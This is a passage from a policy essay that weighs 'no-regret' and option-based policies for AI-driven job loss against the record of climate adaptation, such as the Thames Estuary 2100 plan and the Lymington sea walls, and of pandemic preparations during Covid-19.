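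American Compass, the think tank behind the trainee subsidy, suggests $10,000 a year and would take the money from existing higher education subsidies. Evaluating the proposal therefore requires comparing it with what colleges would have done with the money. A trial whose control group got nothing does not make that comparison.

Job-matching systems are cheaper. Anthropic cites trials of job-recommendation systems in several countries, which found modest effects on re-employment. Even modest effects can justify a low cost if there are vacancies to recommend.

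### Wage insurance

Wage insurance pays people who lose a job and take a worse-paid one, whereas unemployment insurance stops when they find work. The US Trade Adjustment Assistance programme offered wage insurance to workers aged 50 and over, covering half of the drop in pay for up to two years, until the programme's authorisation lapsed in 2022. Someone who went from a $48,000 job to a $40,000 job would have received $4,000 a year.

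Workers laid off at 49 are much like those laid off at 50, so Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive tested wage insurance by comparing people on either side of the age limit. Eligibility raised the chance of being in work by roughly 8 to 17 percentage points in the first two years. Savings on unemployment benefits and extra income tax together covered the government's costs. Critics worry that wage insurance encourages people to settle for poor jobs, but an earlier study by the same group, which Dynan and colleagues cite, found that eligible workers' long-run earnings were not notably different.

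Canada tried a more generous version in the mid-1990s. Its Earnings Supplement Project enrolled about 8,000 displaced workers and offered a randomly chosen group 75% of their lost earnings for up to two years if they took a full-time job within 26 weeks. Only about one in five of those offered the supplement received a payment. The offer raised full-time employment by about four percentage points in the first six months but barely changed unemployment benefit payments, so it did not pay for itself. Germany introduced a top-up for workers aged 50 and over in 2003, but few people claimed it.

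The US programme may have done better because trade-displaced workers could collect extended unemployment benefits while they trained. Without the programme, many would have stayed out of work for a long time, so a bonus for returning early had more room to change their behaviour. If so, the US result would not carry over to an accountant with six months of benefits. One favourable study of a narrow group and one less favourable experiment on a broad group do not show a benefit in every scenario.

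Eligibility rules matter too. Third Way's *AI Disruption Plan* proposes federal wage insurance for workers over a certain age who take lower-paid jobs because of AI. Officials would have to decide whose job loss AI caused, which Dynan and colleagues expect to be hard. They suggest looking instead for mass layoffs or shrinking occupations. Equitable Growth (2026), a Washington think tank, concludes from TAA that speed matters most and that complicated approvals should not delay help. Covering everyone who is laid off would avoid having to prove the cause, but it would cost more and pay many people who didn't need help.

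In a severe scenario with few jobs of any kind, wage insurance would pay almost nobody, so it would be cheap but nearly useless. If jobs remain but pay collapses, as in the version of Anthropic's extreme scenario with flexible wages, it becomes expensive. If a $50,000 job came to pay 42% less, the worker would lose $21,000 a year, and insurance covering half the loss would pay $10,500. The program would also save less on unemployment benefits, since many people would have taken low-paid work quickly without it. Payments would end after two years, even though pay would still be low.

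An older plan gives an idea of the cost in ordinary times. Brookings' *Insuring America's Workers in a New Era of Offshoring* proposed covering half of the earnings loss of permanently displaced full-time workers, up to $10,000 a year for two years. It estimated the cost at about $3.5 billion a year, or $25 per worker. Robert Litan, one of the economists behind that plan, sets out the design and costs of a broader idea for AI in *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era* (2026). No government has tried it, so the costs are projections that depend on how many people lose work and how many claim. A pilot would test the number of claims, but not what severe displacement would do to the budget.

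### Licences and retention credits

About 24% of US workers hold a licence or certification. Anthropic wants federal money for states that recognise each other's licences or shorten the path to qualifying, without loosening the rules on what licensed workers may do. It relies on work by Morris Kleiner and Evan Soltas, who compared occupations that some states license and others don't. They found that licensing raises wages but reduces employment, and that workers and consumers together lose, on average, about 12% of the value the occupation creates.

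This evidence comes from comparing states, not from an experiment, and it covers occupations where states disagree, so it has little bearing on surgeons. Within those limits, the case for the reform holds up well across scenarios. If AI has little effect, consumers still get lower prices and more people get into the work they want. If AI displaces many office workers, they need to move into other occupations faster. The reform also costs little, so skipping it would free up little money for better uses.

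Existing licence-holders lose because they face more competition, and they would lose most in a severe scenario, when more people want their jobs. A measure can raise total benefits in every scenario and still leave one group worse off in all of them.

Retention credits are harder to judge. Anthropic proposes multi-year tax credits for firms that adopt AI and move workers into substantially different roles instead of laying them off. The theory is reasonable. If demand for a skill falls slowly, older workers retire and younger ones choose other work, so fewer people lose a job they can't replace. Several economists have argued for slowing automation on these grounds.

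The credit is hard to restrict to jobs that would otherwise be lost. If it is $5,000 a worker and firms would have kept nine out of ten of those workers anyway, each job saved costs $50,000. The nearest precedents are schemes that subsidise shorter hours in recessions. Evidence from Italy suggests that these preserve jobs during a shock but also support low-productivity firms. In the United States, a pandemic tax credit for keeping employees attracted widespread fraud.

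Nobody has tested a credit tied to AI redeployment. Gina Raimondo, a former US commerce secretary and governor of Rhode Island, said in Masters of Scale's *A bipartisan fight for workers in the age of AI* that she wants states to pilot such credits, as well as wage top-ups. She expects governors to agree only if someone else, such as a philanthropist, helps pay.

### If demand for labour falls for good

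Anthropic distinguishes a temporary shock, after which the labour market settles, from a lasting fall in the demand for human work. If the fall is lasting, it warns about measures that tie income more tightly to employment and expects to phase out some of its own early measures.

The warning seems to apply most to retention credits. They pay firms to keep people in jobs, and after several years those firms and workers would lobby to keep the money, even though people without jobs would need it more. Wage insurance also favors people with jobs, since it pays only those who find work. Yet Anthropic's plan for its worst case includes wage insurance with higher caps and longer duration. One defense is that it helps people whose pay has fallen, but it still seems to conflict with the warning.

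In *Resilient by Design*, Marinescu deals with the conflict by proposing different support for two cases. If joblessness is short-lived, she would use extended unemployment benefits, retraining and wage insurance to protect workers' incomes and help them move to new jobs. If it is widespread and lasting, she would guarantee an income and put less effort into getting people back to work. On this view, many of the usual no-regret policies suit only one of these futures. A no-regret test that considers only that future will approve policies that a government may later have to dismantle.

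### Protection that is worth having without AI

Other economists arrive at a broad list of no-regret policies without forecasting AI at all. The Economic Policy Institute (2026), a think tank close to the labour movement, says its alarm about AI is "pretty low". It argues that technology mostly affects how fast an economy grows, while laws and institutions determine who gets the gains. Because US institutions protected workers badly before AI, it argues that the best "AI policy" is stronger social insurance, easier union organising and low unemployment. *A pro-worker AI policy playbook*, also from the institute, applies this to people who lose a job "for any reason". Equitable Growth's *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation* likewise argues that uncertainty about AI is no excuse for failing to help workers today.

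Past job losses support the need for these policies. Martha Gimbel, in The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI*, points out that industrial robots lowered US employment between 1990 and 2007 without causing mass unemployment, but the workers who lost their jobs still suffered. Dynan and colleagues cite research finding that long-serving male employees had much higher death rates in the year after losing their jobs, and somewhat higher rates even two decades later. These harms occur in every scenario, including the one where AI fizzles.

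Whether the benefits of stronger unemployment insurance exceed its costs in every scenario is a separate question. Longer benefits give people time to find a suitable job, but they also reduce the urgency of looking. Research that Anthropic cites found that this second effect was small in the Great Recession and the pandemic. It is probably larger when jobs are plentiful, and a no-regret policy has to be worthwhile in that scenario too. The answer then depends on how much someone values a laid-off worker's security relative to low taxes, and better forecasts of AI won't settle that.

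If a measure is worth having without AI, one can also ask why governments have not already adopted it. Insulation turned out to have poor returns. For licensing, a more likely reason is that licence-holders defend their position while the consumers who would gain barely notice. The Economic Policy Institute would say that employers have too much power. A long-neglected "no-regret" measure may have hidden costs or just strong opponents, and only a proper evaluation can show which.

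Even careful authors tend to stop short of calling a policy no-regret. Dynan and colleagues suggest starting a modernised Trade Adjustment Assistance programme on a small scale, so the government could expand it if displacement proved severe. They say the cost if it didn't "might not be large", but they don't calculate it. Such a scheme would be low-regret, and part of its value would come from being able to expand it later.

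The table applies the strict test to the measures for workers.

| Measure | Verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Easier entry to licensed occupations | Passes, within the occupations studied | Gains in every scenario at little public cost, though existing licence-holders lose |
| One-to-one job-search help | Passes in mild scenarios | Raised earnings in the WIA experiment, but needs vacancies |
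| Job-matching systems | Probably pass in mild scenarios | Modest effects at low cost |
| Employer-linked sectoral training | Passes in mild scenarios | Large gains for screened applicants in industries that are hiring |
| Wage insurance | Passes in mild scenarios on US evidence only | Paid for itself in the US study but not in Canada |
| Broad retraining | Fails | Unreliable even when jobs are plentiful |
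| Stronger unemployment insurance | Depends on values | Passes for those who put enough weight on workers' security |
| Retention tax credits | Untested | No trial of the proposed design, and possible harm if demand for labour falls for good |
| Litan's transition insurance | Untested | Costs are projections |

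## What has climate adaptation shown about each approach?

Governments have spent money on both approaches in climate adaptation, which means preparing for the floods, heat and drought that a warmer climate brings. Some of the evidence, such as sea levels, is measured, and some is only projected.

### What early warnings and drains return

Storm warnings are the usual example of no-regret adaptation. Storms already kill people and destroy property, so a warning service is useful even if the climate hardly changes. According to the World Resources Institute (WRI 2019), an international panel called the Global Commission on Adaptation found that warnings and similar measures bring benefits of two to ten times their cost. It calculated that spending $1.8 trillion between 2020 and 2030 on early warnings, infrastructure, dryland farming, mangroves and water management could bring net benefits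 of $7.1 trillion.

Early warnings had the best ratio of benefits to costs, at 10:1 or more, compared with 4:1 for sturdier infrastructure, according to IFLScience. Inside Climate News' *Benefits of Investing in Climate Adaptation Far Outweigh Costs, Commission Says* reports the commission's estimates that a day's notice of a storm can cut the damage by 30%, and that spending $800 million on warnings in developing countries could prevent $3 billion to $16 billion of damage a year. Even the low end of that range is almost four times the cost.

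These ratios come from models. Analysts estimate the damage that would happen without a measure and how much of it the measure would prevent, then compare the prevented damage with the measure's cost. *The Economics of Climate Adaptation* (Josephson, Guerra Su and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 14 well-known documents and 98 other papers, and concluded that many of the estimates deserve scepticism. Researchers struggle to separate the effects of climate change from ordinary variation between seasons, to value things that nobody buys or sells, and to find consistent data. The World Bank called the exercise "sophisticated guesswork" in 2010. Josephson and colleagues agree that adaptation can greatly reduce the costs of climate change, but they consider the headline ratios good enough for advocacy and too rough for choosing a particular project.

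WRI's *Strengthening the Investment Case for Climate Adaptation* gives a newer and higher estimate, based on 320 investments in 12 countries between 2014 and 2024. They cost $133 billion and have expected benefits of $1.4 trillion over ten years, or more than $10.50 for every dollar invested. Development banks and climate funds had approved these investments, according to PreventionWeb's *Strengthening the investment case for climate adaptation*. Banks presumably reject projects with low expected returns, so the sample probably overstates the returns on adaptation in general.

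WRI also found that avoided disaster losses often made up less than half of a project's benefits. The rest came from jobs, higher crop yields, better health and other gains, so many projects would be worthwhile even if the disaster never happened. That is very close to the definition of no-regret. But WRI reports that only 8% of the investment appraisals put a full money value on all these kinds of benefit. It infers that true returns are higher than the appraisals suggest, but the missing values also make the no-regret claim harder to check, because the claim depends on those benefits.

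The Michigan home insulation programme delivered only about 30% of its projected savings. If adaptation projects fell short by as much, a benefit-cost ratio of 10:1 would become 3:1, and a ratio of 4:1 would become 1.2:1. A project with a projected ratio of 2:1 would cost more than it returned. Early warnings would probably still be worthwhile, but projects near the bottom of the commission's range would not.

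A more recent estimate for Britain comes from the Climate Change Committee, the government's official advisers. Its *Well-Adapted UK Adaptation investment analysis* (2026) puts the necessary spending at about £11 billion a year, with a range of £7–22 billion, mostly for cooling, flood protection and water management. The estimate assumes a single climate path, with 2°C of warming by 2050, so it cannot show whether the spending would be worthwhile on a milder one. The committee considers many other actions "low-cost and low-regret" because organisations can build them into work they already do, but its cost estimates mostly cover engineering projects.

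Heatwave plans have some of the highest benefit-cost ratios. The chair of Britain's National Heat Risk Commission, writing for the London School of Economics, cites the committee's figures of between 10:1 and 30:1 for the 2040s. Cooling for the most vulnerable 30% of urban areas has a ratio of about 3:1. Heatwaves already kill 1,400 to 3,000 people a year in the UK, so heatwave plans, like storm warnings, are useful in the present climate.

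Drainage is a less clear case. Sayers and Partners' *Cost-effective adaptation research* includes sustainable drainage (ponds, planted channels and porous paving that hold rainwater back) among the measures that would reduce flooding in Britain. Better drains help with today's downpours, so some should be worth the cost in any climate. But engineers have to choose how much rain a drain can carry, and the value of building for the storms of 2080 depends on how the climate changes. The extra capacity may cost little to add if workers have already dug up the road.

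### How London plans for a rising river

The best-known flexible plan is Thames Estuary 2100, which protects London from flooding. The Environment Agency, which manages flood risk in England, published it with its partners in 2012. The plan covers 1.42 million people and £321 billion of homes behind 330 kilometres of walls, embankments and gates. The Thames Barrier in east London closes when a storm tide threatens to flow over the walls upstream.

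The Environment Agency's *Taking an adaptive approach* sets out three phases. Until 2035, the agency and its partners maintain the existing defences and plan the next ones. Between 2035 and 2050, they upgrade defences along the river, and they decide by 2040 what to do about the barrier. After 2050, they carry out that decision and upgrade other defences again before 2100.

Every five years the Environment Agency checks ten indicators, including sea level, river flows, the condition of the defences, the number of barrier closures, and how many people and homes are at risk. Every ten years it revises the whole plan. *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021), the agency's report on the first ten years of monitoring, explains how a review can change the work. The height set for each group of defences stays the same, but the deadline for reaching it becomes earlier if the sea rises faster and later if it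 rises more slowly. If projections change a lot, the agency can switch to a different set of works.

Like any option, the plan has a price, which includes the cost of monitoring and of holding land. Climate London's *Tackling flood risk* lists securing land for future defences among the tasks for 2023 to 2035. Keeping a strip of London riverside empty is expensive because it could be built on, but once there are flats on it, widening the embankment there becomes very costly or impossible.

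The monitoring review found that the sea at Southend, at the mouth of the estuary, rose by about 15 centimetres between 1911 and 2018. That is an average of 1.4 millimetres a year, but the rate since 1990 has been 3.6 millimetres a year. The Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* describes how the plan changed.

| | Plan of 2012 | Update of 2023 |
|---|---|---|
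| Raise defences downstream of the barrier | by 2040 | by 2040 |
| Time allowed for planning that work | 5 years | 10–15 years |
| Raise defences upstream of the barrier | by 2065 | by 2050 |
| Decide on the barrier's future | by 2050 | by 2040 |
| New or upgraded barrier in operation | by 2070 | by 2070 |

The date for raising the upstream defences moved forward 15 years because of limits on how often the barrier can close. Climate London describes the sea as rising at about the rate the original plan expected, but as it rises, more tides threaten the upstream walls and the barrier has to close more often. The agency wants to keep closures to an average of 50 a year, since each closure leaves less time for maintenance. Higher walls upstream let the barrier stay open on more tides, so raising them earlier keeps the barrier reliable for longer.

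The barrier decision moved for a different reason. The completion date is still 2070, but the agency now allows 30 years for planning, approval and construction instead of 20. The time allowed for planning the downstream defences also doubled or tripled, so that planning has to begin between 2025 and 2030, instead of 2035, to meet the 2040 deadline. In both cases, officials had underestimated the lead time but found out early enough to adjust.

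The agency also reopened a choice it had narrowed too soon. The 2012 plan favoured two options, upgrading the present barrier or building a new one at Long Reach. The later economic review found that the costs and benefits of all the options were much closer, so the agency kept them all, including flood storage and a barrier at Gravesend Reach. It will reassess them by 2030.

This is good evidence that monitoring can change a plan. The reviews had dates and a responsible body, and they led to new deadlines, though the update came out in April 2023 instead of 2022 as intended. The case is much weaker evidence that flexible plans save money or lives, because the largest investments are still ahead. So far the agency has mostly maintained defences, collected data and made plans. Nobody knows whether a government in 2040 will choose a barrier on time and pay for it. The potential damage from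 failure is also growing, since the area had 17% more homes in 2021 than in 2009.

### Staged sea walls in Lymington

*Evaluation of flexibility in adaptation projects for climate change* (Kim, Nicholls and colleagues, 2022) compares raising a sea defence in stages with raising it all at once. The 15-kilometre defence, at the town of Lymington on England's south coast, stands about 2.5 metres above the national reference level. Kim and colleagues calculated the value of seven ways to raise it to 3.0, 3.5 or 4.0 metres, in one, two or three stages, under six scenarios of sea-level rise. The scenarios range from a continuation of the past trend to an extreme case in which the sea rises by 2.54 centimetres a year.

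Kim and colleagues applied the rule from the widget factory, comparing the value of building now with the value of waiting, year by year. They assumed that building in stages costs 20–50% more than building the same wall at once, because leaving out the cost of flexibility would make staged building look better than it is. The town pays half of this flexibility premium with each stage. The table gives the value of the main designs in millions of pounds, after costs.

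| Sea-level rise | 3.0 m wall | 3.5 m wall | 4.0 m wall | 3.0 m, then 3.5 m if needed (20% premium) | 3.0 m, then 3.5 m if needed (50% premium) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past trend | 17.3 | 1.1 | not worth building | 10.9 | 4.6 |
| Low | 45.7 | 17.8 | 7.2 | 39.3 | 29.6 |
| Medium | 54.9 | 25.5 | 12.4 | 48.5 | 38.9 |
| High | 67.2 | 36.5 | 20.6 | 61.5 | 51.4 |
| Very high | 131.4 | 135.5 | 105.8 | 151.3 | 139.7 |
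| Extreme | 124.8 | 158.0 | 175.4 | 156.6 | 144.5 |

Kim and colleagues recommend the two-stage wall as the design that does reasonably well in every scenario. It ranks first in the very high scenario, second in the four milder ones, and fourth of the seven designs in the extreme one. The tall wall is best in the extreme scenario but worst in all the others, and the small wall is best in the four milder scenarios but worst in the extreme one.

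The table also shows how much the option costs if the town never uses it. A single 3.5-metre wall costs £64.2 million, so a 20% premium adds £12.8 million, half of it in the first stage. In the low and medium scenarios, the sea never rises by the 55 centimetres or so that would make a second stage worthwhile. The town is left with the small wall and has spent £6.4 million on the option to upgrade, which it never uses. That is exactly the gap between the two columns. In the very high scenario, the town gains £19.9 million from being able to upgrade.

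If the sea can follow only the medium or the very high path, staged building beats the small wall when the chance of the very high path is more than about 24%. With a premium of 50%, that chance has to be above 66%, because the town loses £16 million if it never upgrades and gains only £8.3 million if it does. The case for flexibility therefore depends heavily on how much it costs.

Savage's rule of least regret gives a similar answer without using probabilities. At a 20% premium, the largest regret is £18.8 million for the two-stage wall, £30.7 million for the single 3.5-metre wall, £46.6 million for the tall wall and £50.6 million for the small wall. At a 50% premium, the two-stage wall's largest regret rises to £30.9 million, and it no longer has an advantage over the 3.5-metre wall.

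Adding flexibility can also make a design worse. A design that lets the town continue to 4.0 metres in a third stage is worth less than the two-stage wall in every scenario, including the extreme one. In the extreme scenario, the sea rises so fast that the stages follow each other closely, and the town pays extra for splitting the work but gets little benefit from it.

All these values are upper limits because they assume that the town builds each stage at the best time for the scenario it is in. Kim and colleagues used sea-level projections from 2009 that newer ones have replaced, and they call their estimates of flood damage experimental. They also left out warnings and limits on building near the shore. A real town could combine these measures with a wall and might then be able to wait longer before raising it.

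### Options in real decisions

Real options analysis is harder to apply to large river systems. Kind, Baayen and Botzen (2018), in *Benefits and limitations of real options analysis*, applied it to an entire branch of a Dutch river, where the possible measures were stronger dikes and "room for the river" (giving the water more space to spread out). They found that the method could identify good short-term investments and value later ones, but that it needed detailed maps, many scenarios and subjective choices about which uncertainties to include. They also noted that flood managers hardly ever use it.

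Their practical advice is that engineers should plan for high river flows when a measure has large fixed costs and few alternatives, because changing it later would be expensive. Engineers can plan for lower flows when other measures could make up the difference later. Officials could follow this rule without calculating an option value, and a similar rule would make sense for a computer system that is expensive to rebuild.

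Officials in New Zealand have used real options analysis in actual decisions. *A novel illustration of real options analysis* (Stroombergen and Lawrence, 2022) describes a flood plan and a coastal strategy, both looking 100 years ahead. In Hawke's Bay, a technical group advising the local councils on the coast asked the consultancy Infometrics whether option analysis would add anything to their planning. According to a report that the Coastal Restoration Trust of New Zealand keeps online, the councils' planning question was whether a community should soon move inland, which is effective but expensive, or whether a cheaper measure would be enough while it learned more.

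The consultants found that a strategy that can change course is more likely to cost less than a single fixed option. The Hawke's Bay Regional Council's *Real Options Analysis of Strategies to Manage Coastal Hazard Risks* (2017) gives separate results for places such as Clifton, Haumoana and Te Awanga, because neighbouring stretches of coast face different risks. Stroombergen and Lawrence conclude that the method works even when a threat is imminent and its eventual size is deeply uncertain, and that it can handle the option of moving people away. They are judging applications they present themselves, and the savings are projections, but the cases show that local officials can use the method, which the Dutch study gave some reason to doubt.

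### Can the method work without probabilities?

In 2020 the journal *WIREs Climate Change* published two opposed views of option analysis in the same issue. Kwakkel (2020), in *Is real options analysis fit for purpose in supporting climate adaptation planning*, argued that the method is unsuitable for adaptation. One of his objections is that an option's value depends on what the analyst compares it with, and the right comparison is usually unclear. The flexibility of the Treasury's 2009 sea wall, for example, was worth 35 by one comparison and 20 by another.

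Kwakkel's larger objection is to the probabilities. The usual method weights each scenario by its probability and averages the results, but he considers such weights meaningless over the long periods involved in adaptation. He adds that the average may not occur in any scenario. In the Treasury's river wall example, the expected value is +5, but the government either gains 70 or loses 60. A government building one wall cannot rely on that average the way an insurer relies on averages across thousands of policies, where gains and losses roughly cancel out.

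Wreford, Dittrich and van der Pol (2020), in *The added value of real options analysis for climate change adaptation*, defend the method, provided that analysts design it around the actual decision. They distinguish the traditional version, which relies on probabilities, from newer ones that calculate the value of flexibility separately for each scenario instead of averaging the results. The Lymington table does this, so a reader can use it without accepting anyone's sea-level forecast.

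This answers much of Kwakkel's criticism, but the final choice can still depend on probabilities. The small wall is best in four of Lymington's six scenarios, and choosing it for that reason treats the scenarios as equally likely. Kim and colleagues prefer the staged wall to a single 3.5-metre one partly because they regard the extreme scenario as improbable. Savage's rule doesn't use probabilities, but its result depends on which scenarios are listed. If the list stopped at "high", the small wall would be best in every case and there would be no reason to pay for an option.

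The scenario version has the advantage of leaving the judgement until last and making it visible. A council can see that staged building costs £6.4 million if the sea rises slowly and gains about £20 million or £32 million over the small wall if it rises very fast, then argue about how worried to be. Kwakkel's objection to comparisons still applies, since the £20 million gain over the small wall would be about £16 million over the single 3.5-metre wall.

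### Why AI is harder to plan for than the sea

Sea level rises slowly enough that a review every five years is sufficient. At the rate measured at Southend since 1990, a rise of 55 centimetres takes about 150 years, and even at Lymington's extreme rate it takes about 22. The rise in unemployment in Anthropic's extreme scenario takes less than four years, so all of it could happen between two reviews.

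AI policy has a partial advantage over flood defence because its lead times are shorter. A government needs months to extend unemployment benefits, whereas replacing the Thames Barrier would take 30 years on the Environment Agency's latest estimate. A year's warning might therefore be enough for a well-prepared benefits system. But if change comes so quickly that there is no time between the stages of a response, AI policy is in the same position as Lymington under its extreme scenario, where building the tall wall at once was best.

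Sea level is also easier to measure than AI's effect on jobs. Southend's record goes back more than a century, and the daily effects of tides and storms largely average out over the years. Unemployment figures and layoff announcements are much more ambiguous, because the pandemic or a change in interest rates could explain them too. Thames planners could agree on the number of barrier closures as a measure of how hard the system was working, but labour economists have no single count of how much work AI has taken over.

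## Which pandemic preparations held up when Covid-19 came?

Epidemics give governments much less time to act than rising seas do. China reported the outbreak that became Covid-19 on 31 December 2019, and the British government ordered people to stay at home twelve weeks later. By then governments had spent decades paying for options they could use in a pandemic, including stores of masks, standby vaccine factories, emergency finance and vaccine research. Covid-19 tested all of these at once, so we can ask what each one cost, whether it still worked, and whether governments used it in time.

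### The masks nobody replaced

The US Strategic National Stockpile is a federal store of medicines and equipment for emergencies that exhaust state supplies. During the 2009 swine flu pandemic, officials sent out 85 million N95 respirators, close-fitting masks that block most airborne particles, according to The Press Democrat's *Face masks in the national stockpile have not been substantially replenished*. CBS News' *Face mask shortage in stockpile becomes political issue in election year* puts the figure at about 98 million. Most were never replaced, and the stockpile held about 13 million when Covid-19 arrived, according to Fortune (2020). Health officials thought a severe pandemic might require 3.5 billion, according to The Fiscal Times' *Number of the Day* (2020).

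The stockpile's staff did well with what they had. They shipped about 90% of the relevant stock in three rounds between 11 and 24 March 2020, according to *The Strategic National Stockpile Was Not Positioned to Respond Effectively* (2023), an audit by the US health department's Office of Inspector General. The stockpile failed because nobody had paid to maintain it.

Officials had a budget of about $600 million a year and gave priority to products that hospitals could not easily buy, such as smallpox vaccine, leaving masks to the commercial market. That rule is sensible in ordinary years, but the market sells out when everyone wants masks, which is when a stockpile is most valuable. The United States depended on foreign manufacturers, and hospitals kept only small stocks to save money. HHS placed its first bulk order on 12 March and could not expect large deliveries until the end of April.

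If a mask cost $1, replacing 85 million of them would have taken about 14% of one year's budget. Masks expire, so HHS would have had to repeat the purchase every few years. The sum still looks small beside what HHS spent on other threats. *GAO*, HSToday's summary of a report by Congress's auditors, says HHS committed nearly $5 billion to stockpile products between 2015 and 2021, mostly for anthrax and smallpox. Whether officials chose badly depends on how likely an anthrax attack was, which nobody knows. But they were working from old information, since the last review of the stockpile's contents covered 2016 and the expert group that advised on purchases did not meet from 2018 to 2020.

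The Crimson Contagion exercise came close to helping. HHS ran it over four days in August 2019, and it exposed how hard it would be to restock protective equipment from abroad. HHS circulated the findings in January 2020, the month of the first US cases. But government reviews after swine flu and the 2014 Ebola epidemic had already made much the same point. A drill makes a system more reliable only if someone then pays to fix the problems it exposes.

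### Planning for influenza

Britain's public inquiry into Covid-19, chaired by the former judge Heather Hallett, judged planning more harshly. Hallett (2024) concluded in *The resilience and preparedness of the United Kingdom* that the country "prepared for the wrong pandemic". The government's only pandemic strategy dated from 2011 and covered influenza, and officials largely dropped it when Covid-19 arrived.

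The choice of disease mattered because planners expected to recognise influenza patients by their symptoms. People without symptoms also spread Covid-19, so governments needed mass testing. Britain had no test-and-trace system that it could expand quickly. American planners had not required test kits because they too expected to identify patients by symptoms. Hallett accepts that influenza was the biggest predictable threat and that putting it first was understandable, but she objects that officials effectively excluded everything else.

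Preparing for one disease is a fairly narrow option, but it can work if the next threat happens to be similar, as it did in South Korea. After a serious hospital outbreak of MERS, another coronavirus, in 2015, the country expanded its laboratories and changed its rules so that regulators could approve new tests quickly. By late February 2020, it was testing thousands of people a day.

Britain's stockpile was in poor condition too. Hallett's July 2026 report on procurement found that only a third of England's stockpiled masks were usable and that Scotland had none of the top-grade masks that health workers needed, according to STV News' *Billions of taxpayers' money wasted on PPE failures, Covid inquiry finds*. Ministers appealed to the public for suppliers, and officials received 25,000 offers in 15 weeks but had no effective way to sort them.

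The government spent £14.9 billion on protective equipment and wasted almost £10 billion of it, according to the inquiry's findings as reported by Transparency International UK (2026). This is one of the few hard figures for the cost of improvising, but it probably overstates the cost of being unprepared, because Courthouse News lists overbuying among the causes of the waste, and a government that cannot tell how long a pandemic will last has good reason to order too much.

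### Standby factories

In 2012, HHS chose three sites to keep vaccine-making capacity ready for emergencies. One was Emergent BioSolutions' plant in Baltimore. In May 2020, the government gave Emergent a $628 million contract that required it to keep the reserved capacity ready. Emergent then agreed to make Covid-19 vaccines at the Baltimore plant for Johnson & Johnson and AstraZeneca.

Congressional staff used the company's emails to investigate what followed. *The Coronavirus Vaccine Manufacturing Failures of Emergent BioSolutions* (2022), from the Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis, describes poor cleaning, high staff turnover and temporary workers with little or no pharmaceutical experience. In March 2021, Emergent found that it had contaminated one company's vaccine with the other's. About 240 million doses went to waste in late 2020 and early 2021, another 60 million expired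 in quarantine, and 90 million more failed after production restarted. The subcommittee later raised the total to 525 million.

Regulators released more than 180 million doses, so roughly a quarter of the plant's output was usable. HHS had paid Emergent $330 million by the time it cancelled the contract in November 2021.

The failure was foreseeable. HHS's own auditors and the Food and Drug Administration both reported serious deficiencies in April 2020, before the contract, and the two vaccine companies found more in June. The government went ahead anyway, probably because few other factories were available. In the earlier arithmetic on unreliable systems, q was the chance that the option would work. Officials knew q was low, but they learned it too late to raise it. The time to repair the plant was between 2012 and 2019, when it had little to make.

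Another of the 2012 sites, in Holly Springs, North Carolina, belongs to a company that sells seasonal flu vaccine every year. Regular production and inspection by regulators kept the plant in working order, but only for influenza, and it did not supply America's Covid-19 vaccines. In 2024, when bird flu spread among American cattle, the government turned to the plant's owner for a reserve of vaccine.

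### A payout rule that took fourteen weeks

The World Bank set up the Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility in 2016, after money for the Ebola outbreak in West Africa had arrived slowly. It offered the world's poorest countries up to $425 million of insurance over three years. The Bank sold investors $320 million of bonds and $105 million of similar contracts called swaps. Investors earned interest as long as no large outbreak occurred, and lost some or all of their money if one did (Tacheva, Brown and colleagues, 2025, *The devil's in the detail*).

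The safer bonds paid 6.5 percentage points above the ordinary market rate and the riskier ones 11.1. This extra interest, about $25 million a year, was the main part of the premium, and donor governments paid it.

The facility could pay out only once twelve weeks had passed from the start of the outbreak, at least two countries had recorded 20 deaths each, and cases were growing over a two-week period. Collecting and analysing the figures raised the minimum wait to about 14 weeks. For Covid-19, the earliest possible payout date was 9 April 2020. On 27 April the facility awarded $195.84 million to 64 countries, about $3 million each, and the last of the money reached them by September.

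The facility's insurance had already failed to pay out during the Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of Congo. By July 2019 about 1,700 people had died there, but too few had died in any second country to trigger a payout. *Consider inequality* reports that only two outbreaks since 2006 would have met its conditions. Delay is expensive in an epidemic. The World Health Organization put the cost of responding to Ebola in 2014 at $5 million in the first month, $71 million three months later, and $490 million a month after that.

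The conditions were strict because investors will not price a risk they can't define, and looser conditions would have meant higher interest. The insurance paid out more than it cost, but the money arrived in May, too late to help a country find its first cases in February. A separate cash fund, whose committee could use its judgment, paid $61.4 million towards the response to the two Congolese Ebola outbreaks. The World Bank did not renew the insurance, which ended in April 2021.

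The World Bank's facility was new and had no other use. The International Finance Facility for Immunisation had paid for childhood vaccines since 2006 by selling bonds backed by governments' aid pledges. In 2020 it switched to Covid-19 without needing any trigger and raised $975 million for vaccines in poorer countries. Being in regular use helped it raise money quickly, but only $248 million of the $975 million had reached the vaccine programme by the end of 2023.

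### What earlier research bought

Scientists designed the first Covid-19 vaccines within days of seeing the virus's genetic code because they had already done much of the work. After SARS in 2002 and MERS in 2012, researchers at the US National Institutes of Health and several universities studied the spike protein that coronaviruses use to enter cells. By 2017 they knew how to lock it into the shape that produces the best immune response. Other teams had spent decades developing ways to deliver messenger RNA (mRNA), a molecule that carries the instructions for making a protein.

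Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic code in January 2020. The US company Moderna gave its vaccine to the first volunteer about nine weeks later, on 16 March, and US regulators authorised a similar vaccine from Pfizer and BioNTech on 11 December.

*US public investment in development of mRNA covid-19 vaccines* (Lalani, Nagar and colleagues, 2023) traced $337 million of US government spending on the research behind these vaccines between 1985 and 2019, almost the same amount as HHS paid Emergent. The comparison favors research because it counts only a line of work that succeeded. Governments also paid for decades of HIV vaccine trials that failed, and private investors put far more into Moderna and BioNTech than the government had. Research is still the cheapest of the pandemic options relative to what it delivered, and scientists could have used the same method against a different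 virus.

Companies normally wait for trial results before building production lines, since most vaccine candidates fail. In 2020 the US government removed that delay by paying for factories and ordering doses while the trials were still running. Paying early is also a kind of option, in which the buyer funds capacity for several vaccines, uses the ones that work and loses the money spent on the rest.

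The United States backed six main vaccine candidates. If each had one chance in five of success, and their chances were independent, at least one would succeed 74% of the time (1 − 0.8⁶). The chances were not independent, because all six vaccines targeted the spike protein, but officials reduced the risk of a shared failure by choosing two vaccines from each of three technologies.

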